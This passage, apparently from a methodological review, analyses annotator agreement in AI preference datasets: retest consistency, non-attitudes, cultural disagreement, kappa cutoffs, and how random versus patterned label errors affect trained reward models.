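Fatigue lowers agreement instead. Amidei, following Krippendorff, warns that repeating items can make annotators careless, easily distracted and less strict. A partial remedy is to also compare one person's first answer with another person's second, so that fatigue affects both the same-person and the different-person agreement rates. The difference between these rates is then twice the covariance between people's leanings in the first round and in the second, so it measures only the differences between people that last across rounds.

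People may also change their minds. Two earlier studies in Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues' review found that consistency fell as the time between annotations grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. The hate-speech study found no clear further fall between two and eight weeks, though it had little data. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's kidney choices in each session and found that the models' predictions diverged as the time between sessions increased. Fading memory and changing opinions would both produce such a decline.

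A third round helps separate a slip from a change of mind. If a person's answers vary at random around a fixed leaning, the answer that differs from the other two is equally likely to come in any round. If the person changes their mind once and keeps the new view, the differing answer always comes first or last. It is therefore evidence of real change if A, B, B and A, A, B together occur more than twice as often as A, B, A.

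Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. Some participants considered fewer patient features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. The study leaves open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination. A simplified rule could come from reflection or from boredom after dozens of comparisons in a day.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a different session where possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. A self-agreement rate of 75% measured from those 500 repeats would have a margin of error of about four points for the group and eight or nine points for each person. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too low for judging individuals,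 since 20 repeats give a margin of about 19 points.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some annotators have no preference that a label could record. They draw on two findings from the behavioural sciences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. He called these answers non-attitudes because the people giving them had no opinion on the question. Psychologists later showed that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

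The distinction affects what a developer should do. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes because they contain no information about values. A constructed preference contains some, because it reflects considerations the person cares about, but it may not hold under a different wording or on another occasion.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

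Neither percentage is a retest rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In the other 71, the text differed at least slightly, so the person may have had a reason to change the score. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

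The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected the other four to differ in harm. In one pair, for instance, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school holds about its pupils. People who scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher responded as expected, but the 35.7% still includes them as inconsistent. The researchers' detailed classification implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of scores are of this kind.

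A stricter, more informative count in the same paper includes differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction for the other pairs. These make up 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6%. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one supposedly equivalent pair, about finding weaknesses in software, the first prompt includes "without exploiting them" and the second is a request for detailed steps, so a careful annotator could reasonably find the second more harmful.

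The best evidence for non-attitudes comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored the same response from the same model differently. One annotator scored a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

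All 44 cases were selected because their scores were at least 15 points apart, so the 57% does not measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also reports that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, and treats this pattern as support for its categories. But the coders used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude, so the pattern is partly a result of how they coded the cases.

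Some of these cases may have another explanation. The paper describes PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. One person scored two identical replies beginning "You're welcome!" at 100 and 50, but may have been rating how helpful each preceding conversation was. If so, the two scores were for different items.

### Whether inconsistent annotators judge harm differently

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes labels towards leniency rather than adding random noise.

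The measure behind this result divides the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The measure doesn't involve repeated items, however.

People who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Suppose a strict annotator gives five prompts on one theme 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and a lenient one gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. They rank the prompts identically, and both might repeat their scores exactly in a retest. The variance is 62.5 for the strict annotator's scores and 1,000 for the lenient one's. If random selections of each person's scores have a variance of 1,000, the strict annotator's ratio is 0.06 and the lenient one's is 1. The lenient annotator would count as inconsistent under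 this measure because they distinguished more sharply between mild and severe prompts.

Dividing by each person's own spread solves this problem for someone who uses a narrow range everywhere, but not for someone who scores harmful themes near 100 and harmless ones near 0. The reported correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm scores could therefore come partly from the shape of the scale. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the same prompts and check whether lenient annotators contradict themselves more often at comparable points on the scale.

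Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and found that drawing only from the more consistent half of the pool reversed 17 majority labels, while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Some reversals should therefore be expected from any restriction of the pool. The paper does not explain how these counts produce the 18.6%, and it leaves open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

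### Why steady answers can be wrong

An annotator who always picks the response on the left will have perfect self-agreement if the interface repeats the layout and zero if it swaps the two responses. The kidney studies randomised the order each time for this reason. Swapping does not catch someone who always picks the longer response, or someone who consistently reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

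Selecting annotators for consistency may favour people who use simple rules. Keswani and colleagues found that participants who spread their attention over more features of the patients were less consistent, after allowing for the difficulty of the comparison. A rule such as "always choose the patient with more children" is easy to apply the same way twice. Language models were also more consistent than Shvets's expert, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85 for their segment labels, but their runs were much closer together in time, and greater consistency does not make their readings of the myths better.

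Amidei proposes a consistency check that needs no second session. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. When ties are not allowed, random answers satisfy this condition in 75% of cases, and Amidei considers the method unsuitable for such designs. People who share a clear ranking but answer against it 15% of the time would satisfy the condition in 87% of cases, while someone who always picks the longer response would satisfy it every time.

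A label may still be useful even if the annotator gives a different answer on the retest. Someone who picks A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a person may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A reward model can represent this preference by scoring A modestly higher, provided that the developer keeps both answers when they conflict.

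## Whether people who disagree are judging the same thing

Retests can separate people who contradict themselves from people who hold different views. They can't show why the views differ, because two annotators may each answer consistently while applying different standards. That possibility is behind the main argument against using any fixed cutoff for preference labels:

1. High agreement is evidence of good labels only if the annotators are all measuring the same quantity.
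2. People and cultures legitimately differ in which AI responses they prefer.
3. Low agreement about preferences therefore need not mean that the labels are bad.

This conclusion is limited, since labels with low agreement may still be bad for other reasons. It also holds only to the extent that the differences between people are legitimate, and a preference label usually mixes matters of taste with matters that have a right answer.

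### When agreement is evidence of quality

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive projects, where annotators apply one written standard, as moderators apply a company's content policy, from descriptive projects, where annotators report their own views. Disagreement in a prescriptive project means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, so agreement is a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Röttger and colleagues argue that in a descriptive project, an agreement coefficient can at best show how subjective the task is.

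They tested the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

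Only the labels made with detailed guidelines would pass a cutoff of 0.667. Those are the right labels for enforcing a policy, but they would be a poor measure of what people find hateful. The group given a short definition is the most instructive for preference data. Their question seems to have a standard answer, yet they agreed no better than people reporting their feelings, and the posts that divided them were not systematically different. They seem to have relied on their own views. A project that asks which response is "more helpful" without defining the word is in much the same position.

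Röttger and colleagues go slightly too far in denying that agreement can measure quality in a descriptive project. Careless clicking also lowers kappa, so a low value is a reason to look for errors, although it can't show whether errors or honest differences caused it.

Annotators can also measure the same quantity and still have a low kappa. Suppose two people rank a set of responses from safest to most dangerous in exactly the same order, but one calls the worst half unsafe and the other only the worst tenth. They match on 60% of responses, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.20. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a model from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, that separates strictness from the thing being rated. For a survey about hateful comments, the model is

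log(P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hateful a comment must be to get a yes to the question (higher for "calls for genocide" than for "is disrespectful"). α is the rater's reluctance to call things hateful, and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to answer k from the one below. In a working scale the thresholds rise with k, because "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than "agree".

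Sachdeva and Boudol fitted this model to ratings by nine language models. The results show that raters can agree closely even when the scale is faulty. On the question about violence, the language models' ratings had an alpha of 0.758, well above 0.667, but the thresholds were out of order, so the five answers did not work as five steps. A similar problem had arisen with human raters on the genocide question, and the survey's creators reduced its five answers to two.

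### One word, several questions

A survey question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "Which response is more helpful?", which lacks this property if some people take "helpful" to mean informative and others emotionally supportive.

Suppose that in every pair one response is more informative and the other is more supportive. If 60% of annotators read "helpful" as informative, 40% read it as supportive, and nobody makes a mistake, two random annotators will match 52% of the time and kappa will be 0.04. If the developer had asked separately which response was more informative and which was more supportive, kappa would have been 1 for each question. Replacing these annotators with others from the same pool would not improve agreement on the original question.

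Since retests can't detect this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question and testing for differential item functioning. That test checks whether people from different groups answer an item differently even when they are alike on the trait the item is meant to measure. With preference labels, an analyst could select pairs of responses with similar gaps in accuracy, length and warmth, and test whether two groups still choose differently.

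Such a test would show that the groups weigh the features differently, but not whether they understand "helpful" differently or want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question in the first case and consider personalising the assistant in the second. To tell the two apart, the developer could also ask people which response they would rather receive. If the groups then choose alike, the disagreement came from the word "helpful". If they still differ, better wording is unlikely to remove the disagreement.

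Groups can differ in how readily they use an option to say that they don't understand an item. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. On average, annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the Sinosphere, a group of East Asian countries that includes China. People in mostly English-speaking regions are unlikely to understand English comments less well, so they may have been readier to admit confusion. If so, some annotators elsewhere rated comments they only partly understood, and some of the regional disagreement about offensiveness could reflect language rather than values.

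### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the split over the gold and silver necklaces, provide the most direct evidence about whether preferences differ legitimately. They found divided preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Kappa, with disagreements weighted by the square of their size in steps, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both below every usual cutoff. They then classified the causes of the disagreements. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The last column does not come from their paper.

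| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Is there a shared answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | No |
| Format | 20% | 32% | No |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Only the user knows |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Only if a policy sets one |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Partly |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | No |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Yes |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Depends on the reader |
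| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Only if a policy sets one |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | Usually |

The researchers judged that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements. This supports the claim that most disagreement is legitimate, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length, so length is easy to name as a cause. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, their alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref, above the 0.667 cutoff, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, below it. The researchers also left out pairs on which every annotator had declared a tie or only a slight preference, where random choices are probably most common.

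Strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of real differences than slight ones. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and at least one significantly preferred the second. Carelessness may explain some of these disagreements, but it is a less plausible explanation than when both preferences are slight.

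*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines and "signal" when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. A single comparison can contain both. One annotator may miss a factual error in the longer response, while another sees the error but thinks the response's clear explanation outweighs it. Annotators can often reasonably disagree about how much the error should count, but not about whether it exists.

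Annotators may also disagree because a request is unclear. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt. Annotators who choose between them may be guessing what the user wanted rather than expressing their own preferences, and a sentence of context from the user might end the disagreement.

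Some factual questions also have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Two people who accept both answers could appear to disagree if the interface forces them to choose one.

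To avoid this, Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each response separately. Three people judged the three responses to each of 107 prompts. On average, a person accepted nearly two of a prompt's three responses (625 of 963 judgments, or 65%), so a forced choice would clearly have hidden much of what they found acceptable. The researchers also stress that a majority accepted more than one response on 79% of prompts, which they call hidden consensus. But people who accepted 65% of responses at random would produce almost the same result. At least two of three people would accept a given response 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would reach that majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% is therefore good evidence that people accept many responses, but not that they agree about which ones are acceptable.

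The case against cutoffs is strong for length, format and taste, but weak for accuracy and for following explicit instructions. A developer could ask about these separately, requiring high agreement on whether a response contains an error or breaks an instruction, and no minimum agreement on overall preferences. Annotators might still disagree about how serious an error is, so the first question should be only whether there is one.

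### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

Different kinds of annotator might also have legitimately different standards. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used those labels to measure how much the choice of annotator pool matters. Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a pool don't vary.

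Such frequent disagreement makes it hard to say what "the experts" preferred, because two people who disagree have no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group declared a tie and the other a winner. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

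For the full dataset, the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats a pool that splits:

| Rule for a split pool | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

If one expert chooses A, the other chooses B, and both crowdworkers choose B, a rule that breaks splits in favour of A records opposite winners for the two pools, even though one expert agreed with the crowd. Recording the experts' split as a tie avoids this. The lowest figure in the table, 2.5%, is consistent with the 9.2%. When every split becomes a tie, opposite winners can occur only if both pools are unanimous, so both figures count the same comparisons, about 265, which are 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5%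 of 10,461.

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because people are more likely to be unanimous on easy items. But it may overstate how far experts differ from crowdworkers, because two unanimous pairs from the same pool would also sometimes name opposite winners. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical tastes, and on every comparison 65% of them favour one response, 16% favour the other and 19% call it a tie. Two annotators would disagree 52% of the time. When two pairs were each unanimous, their labels would differ 23% of the time and they would name opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the observed ones, even though the two pools in the example don't differ.

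Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would lower the rates for identical pools. Some of the reversals may well therefore reflect a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Normalised cross-kappa could estimate the size of that difference, and MultiPref has the two labels per pool that it requires. Without such a baseline, Jha's results are convincing evidence that two-person labels are unstable, but much weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

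The instability matters less for averages, and both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this match is partly luck, since at least one model changed position in 28% of resamples of the comparisons, and estimates that a ranking of ten models would change 86% of the time. Three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts' majority. How often an automatic judge agrees with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

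### Agreement within and between cultures

PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, can't measure agreement between annotators, because each participant rated responses only in their own conversations and no two people judged the same item. Comparing countries' average ratings doesn't isolate cultural differences in preferences, since their participants also asked different questions. A developer could show PRISM conversations to new annotators, but those annotators would be judging replies to someone else's request.

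Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave the same choices to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language, with four responses to choose from. For most prompts, two of the responses expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and a third was balanced. The average preference was close to balanced. But every country had a substantial share of people with each combination of values, so nationality would be a poor guide to a person's choices.

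This is strong evidence that people want different things when the options differ in values, but the researchers wrote the options to differ, so it doesn't show how often values divide people in ordinary preference data. Averaged across models, four responses sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

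The choice of responses can therefore determine whether cultural disagreement appears at all. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and half of the annotators would like a religious reply. If both responses are secular and one is badly written, 95% of annotators might choose the better one, giving a kappa of 0.81. If one is secular and the other religious, they split evenly and kappa is 0. High agreement on ordinary pairs may mean only that the annotators had no opportunity to disagree about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built their dataset, *Community Alignment*, with the more varied responses, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

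People from the same country also disagree about which responses suit their country. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) had annotators compare an ordinary model's answers to children's questions with those of a model adapted with rules for each country. Kappa for the general comparison was 0.452. In a separate cultural comparison, three annotators from each of four countries judged 50 pairs. Their pooled choices favoured the adapted model in all four countries, including 68.7% of choices in Pakistan, but annotators from the same country still disagreed. The paper therefore rejects a single cultural gold standard and does not treat the result as support for each individual rule.

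When rating whether comments were offensive, people agreed with raters from other regions almost as much as with raters from their own. The table uses alphas that Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated from the *D3CODE* ratings, counting a score of 3 or more out of 5 as offensive. The last column gives estimates of normalised cross-kappa, which assume that people outside each region have an alpha of 0.107 among themselves, close to the worldwide figures for men (0.105) and women (0.110).

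| Region | Alpha within the region | Agreement with everyone else | Normalised (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.89 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 0.84 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 0.92 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.95 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.92 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.94 |
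| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.90 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same region. Culture still matters, since Prabhakaran and colleagues found that people in several regions agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders. "Everyone else" also combines seven regions, which could hide a sharp difference between two of them, like the one over contentment in the three-city study of facial expressions. Half the comments were sampled to favour ones that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so all the alphas are probably lower than they would be for typical comments.

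The chatbot safety labels from the United States follow the same pattern. Alpha ranged from 0.145 among White and Asian annotators to 0.215 among Latine annotators, and each racial group's agreement with everyone else was between 0.159 and 0.189. The second claim in the argument is right that people differ legitimately, but differences between cultures are only a small part of that variation.

### Applying a cutoff within each group

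A defender of cutoffs can accept all this and still ask how anyone knows that the annotators are judging the same thing. Artstein and Poesio write that when different people consistently produce similar labels, we can infer that they understand the guidelines in a similar way. Without a minimum level of agreement, random clicking could pass as diversity. If cultures differ, the team can apply the cutoff within each one, which allows each group its own standard but still requires its members to share one.

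The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the usual cutoffs would reject every group in the table and in the American safety data. Groups with shared experience don't necessarily agree more. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), people rated the distress expressed in posts from online communities. Alpha was between about 0.29 and 0.54, both among raters who shared the community's demographic identity and among outsiders.

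A group that fails the cutoff may still have something in common. The 57 women in the safety data had an alpha of only 0.160, but by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of their labels has a reliability of 0.92. Another 57 women from the same pool would rank the conversations in nearly the same order, which could not happen if they were clicking at random. The labels therefore carry information about the conversations. This doesn't prove that the women share one standard, because a pool that reads "helpful" in two ways would also divide in the same proportions each time.

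A group can also fail an agreement cutoff because its members give all the items similar ratings. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the stories. It was 0.81 for the Hausa raters, 0.60 to 0.63 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu raters, and 0.33 for the Xichangana raters. The Xichangana raters agreed that the stories were culturally inadequate and gave them similarly low scores, but differed on the finer distinctions.

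The correlation is low because the stories' true scores vary little. If raters' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the true scores have one of 15, the correlation is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, it falls to 16 / (16 + 25) = 0.39, even with equally careful raters. An agreement cutoff applied within each community would discard the Xichangana ratings, although they contain the clearest criticism of the stories. Discarding them would be right if the aim were to choose the best of these stories, because the ratings hardly distinguish between them.

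A cutoff is least reliable for the smallest groups, which are also the least likely to shape a majority label. In *D3CODE*, 41 annotators did not identify as men or women, and their alpha of 0.209 was about double the alpha for men or for women. But each annotator labelled only a small batch of comments. If the batches were assigned at random, only about six pairs of these 41 people would have labelled the same one, so whether the group passed a cutoff would depend on a few people. The American safety data avoid this problem because everyone labelled every conversation, but some of the groups are still tiny. They include only nine Asian women, and dividing them by age would leave even fewer in each group.

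People also belong to several groups at once. In the safety data, alpha was 0.160 for women, 0.145 for White annotators, 0.114 for White women and 0.218 for White men. With a minimum alpha of 0.15, a White woman's labels would pass if the analyst grouped people by gender but fail if they were grouped by race. The higher cutoffs in actual use would create the same ambiguity whenever one overlapping group fell above the cutoff and another below it.

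Narrower demographic groups don't reliably share clearer standards. In the Indian cultural sphere, agreement (alpha) was 0.103 overall but 0.070 among women, 0.063 among people aged 18 to 30 and 0.060 among those aged 30 to 50. In the Sinosphere, it was 0.033 for people aged 30 to 50 and 0.137 for those over 50. An analyst could instead group annotators by how they labelled, but this would raise agreement within the groups even if the labels were random. Davani and colleagues avoided this circularity by grouping people by their answers to a separate questionnaire about moral values.

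Developers can look for carelessness without requiring agreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), whose *DICES Dataset* is the source of the American safety labels, removed 19 of 123 annotators for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who called one of five plainly harmless comments offensive. These checks remove some annotators whose carelessness could be excused as diversity of opinion, but they can't show that the rest understood the question the same way. To check that, a developer has to vary the question's wording, interview annotators about what they took it to mean, or ask about accuracy, tone and length separately.

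## What label agreement predicts about the trained reward model

A useful measure of label quality should predict how good the trained reward model will be. Kappa does this fairly well when annotators' errors are random, but it can mislead when the errors follow a pattern, because the reward model learns the pattern.

### Random errors

Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose the first response, but that accidents reverse each label with probability e, whatever the two responses are. A recorded label favours the first response if an annotator chose it and no accident happened, or if an annotator chose the second and an accident did happen:

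p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives the effect on the margin:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below one half, the margin shrinks but keeps its sign, so the more popular response still gets more labels. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model.

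If annotators record the wrong choice at random with probability e = 0.2, a response that 70% of people prefer receives 62% of the labels. A developer would then need about three times as many labels as without errors to identify the favourite with the same confidence. For two-way choices shown in shuffled order, kappa is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of people who prefer a given response. Random errors multiply kappa by (1 − 2e)², or 0.36 here, so it falls roughly in proportion to the information each label provides. If random errors are the only difference between two sets of labels for the same pairs, a developer needs about twice as many labels when kappa is 0.3 as when it is 0.6.

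Random errors also shrink the differences between scores. At an error rate of e = 0.2, a two-point lead in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks to about one point, and no lead on a single pair can exceed 1.4 points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much label noise training can tolerate. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its labels. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, mostly on close pairs. Two annotators with that much independent noise would have a kappa between 0.11 and 0.33, which is below every usual cutoff. Yet the benefit of optimising against the small models still grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number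 of comparisons, just as it did without the noise. The noise only increased the amount of data needed for the errors to average out.

Under that formula, moderate noise does little harm. If the formula held exactly and data were the only limit, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 100,000 would lose less than 5% of the benefit. This is a best case because the researchers generated the noise from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it contained no misleading pattern.

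Finding individual errors is much harder than averaging them out. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider an analyst who knows the true scores and must decide from one label whether it was accidentally reversed. If reversals are as common as correct labels, the analyst will be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)), where d is the higher-scored response's lead. This probability is 27% for a lead of one point and 12% for a lead of two.

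Their training method therefore intervenes only when the model clearly contradicts a label, and reverses the label if the contradiction is strong enough. They flipped 10–30% of a dataset's labels and trained a language model on the result. Its win rate did not fall as they flipped more labels, and it beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. But the model also contradicts labels from people with unusual tastes, so the method could reverse honest minority preferences along with mistakes.

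### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose in every pair, 40% of people prefer the longer response. The table compares careful annotators with two groups who judge carefully only half the time.

| What annotators do | Labels for the longer response | Kappa | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judge carefully | 40% | 0.04 | Shorter is slightly better |
| Toss a coin half the time | 45% | 0.01 | Shorter is very slightly better |
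| Pick the longer response half the time | 70% | 0.16 | Longer is clearly better |

A reward model trained on the labels with the highest kappa learns the opposite of what people want. Collecting more of these labels makes this worse, because it strengthens the model's preference for longer responses.

All three sets would fail a cutoff of 0.667, so the cutoff would not distinguish the bad one from the others. Replication would identify it if the new annotators judged carefully. Normalised cross-kappa between the careful annotators and those with the length habit is −1, because the two groups favour opposite responses on every pair. If the new annotators had the same habit, normalised cross-kappa would be 1 and replication would not reveal the problem.

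*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a similar problem with user feedback. People often ignored the thumbs-up button when the assistant asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured verbose responses over clarifying questions. Inconsistent annotators may also err in one direction, as the lenient harm scores in PluriHarms suggest, so a developer can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

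### Simulating both kinds of error

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested the 0.8 cutoff that Carletta had helped introduce to language research. They traced it to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 book that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. This remark does not show how well a model will learn from labels.

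Nobody knows the correct labels in real data, so Reidsma and Carletta created artificial data. Each of the 3,000 items had one feature with five possible values and one correct label out of five possible labels. A simulated annotator then introduced errors into these labels. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the resulting labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000 items, once against the annotator's labels and once against the correct ones.

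They varied the relationship between the feature and the correct label across eight strengths, from weak to very strong. They varied the number of errors across 200 levels, which gave kappas from 0 to 1. They also varied whether the errors were random or came from overusing the least common label.

When the annotator's errors were random, the network learned well even at very low kappas. Ordinary testing, which scores the network against the annotator's labels, underestimated its accuracy because some of its apparent mistakes were the annotator's.

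Overusing one label had the opposite effect. The network learned to overuse it too, which matched the annotator's labels in the test set. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, this inflated the measured accuracy once kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, the inflation began at kappas that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak one it could begin above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta concluded that a kappa of 0.8 is neither necessary for successful learning nor a guarantee of it. Using alpha instead of kappa, or changing the amount of data, made little difference.

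The simulation is much simpler than reward modelling, so its exact turning points are unlikely to apply there. The main result should still hold, because it depends only on whether the errors contain a pattern that a model can learn.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether their labels are still associated, which would reveal a pattern. This test doesn't work for two-way preferences, because annotators who disagree have always chosen opposite responses. A developer can instead check whether rushed annotators favour length or formatting more than careful annotators do.

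Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement is a poor guide to how well a model will learn, but reply that it was never meant to predict this. Researchers measure reliability to check whether the labels capture something real. A model may easily learn a meaningless pattern, so Artstein and Poesio still require an acceptable level of agreement as a minimum.

They correctly reply that successful training does not validate labels, since a reward model could predict the length-biased labels in the table very well. But a minimum kappa doesn't solve this problem either, because the length bias raised agreement. Their requirement also concerns individual annotators, while many developers only need the share of people who prefer each response to be reproducible.

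### The reliability of an average

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly such shares become reliable. For two-way labels, let the share of the pool that chooses the first response vary across pairs with variance σ², around an overall average of π. If an analyst codes each label as 1 or 0, one label has a total variance of π(1 − π). Its reliability is the part of this variance that comes from real differences between pairs:

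r = σ² / (π(1 − π))

This is also kappa, if the analyst estimates chance agreement from pooled shares. Averaging k independent labels keeps σ² and divides the remaining variance by k, so

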